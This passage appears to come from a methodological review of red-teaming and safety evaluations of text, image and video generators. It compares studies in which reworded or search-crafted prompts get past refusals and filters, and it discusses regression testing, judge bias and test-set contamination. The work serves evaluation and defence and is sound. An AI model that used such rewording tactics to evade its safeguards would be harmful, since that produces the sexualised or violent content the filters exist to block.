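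| AILuminate v0.5 | Benchmark's base requests | Every attack tactic | 44 models that write text | One plain, one per tactic | Models with measured errors | Attacks probably lower safety, by an uncertain amount |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt, by Zhang and colleagues | Older sets and GPT-4o, filtered by two image models | None | Eight open image models | Two, either counts | Small vision model | Which listed elements each model will draw |
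| Audit by Golchin and Wetter | AdvBench and HarmBench | Reworded by GPT-5.1 | Ten language models | One original, one reworded | GPT-5.1, partly checked by experts | Refusing blunt requests does not ensure refusing reworded ones |
| RISE, by Kharlapenko and colleagues | Language model guided by a search | Prompts written to evade safeguards | Commercial image generators | Three, any counts | Gemini, then people for nudity | A determined search can find violations |
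| GPT-4o images, by OpenAI | Testers, synthetic conversations, realistic scenarios | Some jailbreaks | Filters with and without chat-model refusals | Unclear | Automated grader | What the extra refusals prevent and cost |
| Sora 2, by OpenAI | Red teamers | Some jailbreaks | Output filters alone | Unclear | Automated grader | How well the filters sort these videos |
| Images 2.0, by OpenAI | Purpose-built hard prompts | Unclear | Generator and two filters | One, or about two in thinking mode | Consensus of ten model judgments | How far the filters' catches overlap |
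| Images 2.5, by OpenAI | Purpose-built hard prompts | Some jailbreaks | Whole system, old and new versions | Apparently one | Automated grader | Whether versions differ on these prompts |
| Grok, 2026 | Ordinary users | None needed | Public account on X | As many as users made | AI models, with some human checks | How much of the output was sexualised |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | Joke prompt in circulation | Slight change | ChatGPT | Unknown | Researchers and reporters | Such pictures can occur |

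The last row is an existence proof, which doesn't require a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such findings from their argument because one harmful picture is enough to show that a fault exists.

The absolute rates in the table are mostly not comparable. *InGuard* points out that image test sets differ in how reliably their prompts produce harmful pictures, so a higher rate may only mean that a set contains more effective prompts. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the testers can keep the requests and the judge the same, and several of these comparisons agree.

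Good results on familiar wording do not carry over to new wording. This held for the language models that Golchin and Wetter tested, the image generators in the *RISE* audit, and Grok after X's restrictions in January. These studies used very different methods, so a flaw in one is unlikely to explain why their results agree. Across the tests of video generators, altered wording often reduced harmful output from a weak generator with no filter.

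The studies differ on whether filters work better on prompts or on images. Text filters did better in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, though its design favoured them, while the image filter did better in OpenAI's test of Images 2.0. The two tests used different filters and different requests.

The evidence on whether more capable generators are more dangerous is similarly mixed. Settling the question would require testing the generators on a common set of prompts that does not favour any of them.

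### Fixed sets as regression tests

Running the same prompts on each version of a system can reveal a regression, meaning a change that makes the system worse, even if the choice of prompts makes the success rates poor estimates of the risk in ordinary use. Suppose 2% of the prompts produce harmful pictures with the old version and 6% with the new one. If the other test conditions stayed the same and the rise is too large to be chance, the new version handles those prompts worse.

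McNemar's test, which OpenAI used to compare Images 2.5 with 2.0, suits this purpose, but it can miss changes in a small category. If six prompts change in one direction and none in the other, the probability of a result that lopsided arising by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, under the exact two-sided version. With five changes, it is about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold. In OpenAI's extremism category, which had about 39 prompts, five could therefore have gone from safe to unsafe without a significant result.

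OpenAI said that minor regressions were not statistically significant. In the wrongdoing category, the estimated number of unsafe pictures shown rose from 6 with version 2.0 to 7 with Sunburst and 8 with Flare. Changes this small could easily be chance, but the test was also too small to rule out a modest regression.

OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number. Twelve reached the threshold, when about three would be expected to by chance if nothing had changed. Many of the outcomes are related, since a rise in safe pictures usually means fewer blocked requests. Even so, the overall increase in safe pictures is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

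A regression test is reliable only if testers rerun the old version alongside the new one, with the same settings and number of attempts. According to *evalci*, a language model's results can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Rerunning the old version is especially important when testers chose the prompts for their success on that version, because the success rate would probably fall in a second run even on the same version, as it did with Six-CD.

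The judge must also be equally accurate on both versions. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mislabeled Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful because of their unusual style, which rarely happened with other models. A new version of an image generator could likewise draw harmless substitutes that an old judge mislabels as harmful. People should therefore label some outputs from each version to check the judge.

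Finally, the developer must not have used the test prompts to train the generator or tune its filters. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a development team that adds a test set to the training data before testing the new version. The new version may then score better on those prompts without improving on others. A worse score would still be a useful warning, so this contamination mainly undermines claims of progress.

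Public sets are particularly exposed because their prompts can enter training data by accident. A developer can check for this by keeping some prompts private and writing new ones in the same way. If the harmful rate falls on the old prompts but not on the new ones, the developer has probably fixed particular wordings but not the general weakness.

The ChatGPT fault persisted despite safeguards added after disclosures in January 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*. A regression test that contained only the disclosed wording might have shown the fault as fixed. Testers therefore need to add new prompts regularly and run them on both the old and new versions to keep the comparison fair.
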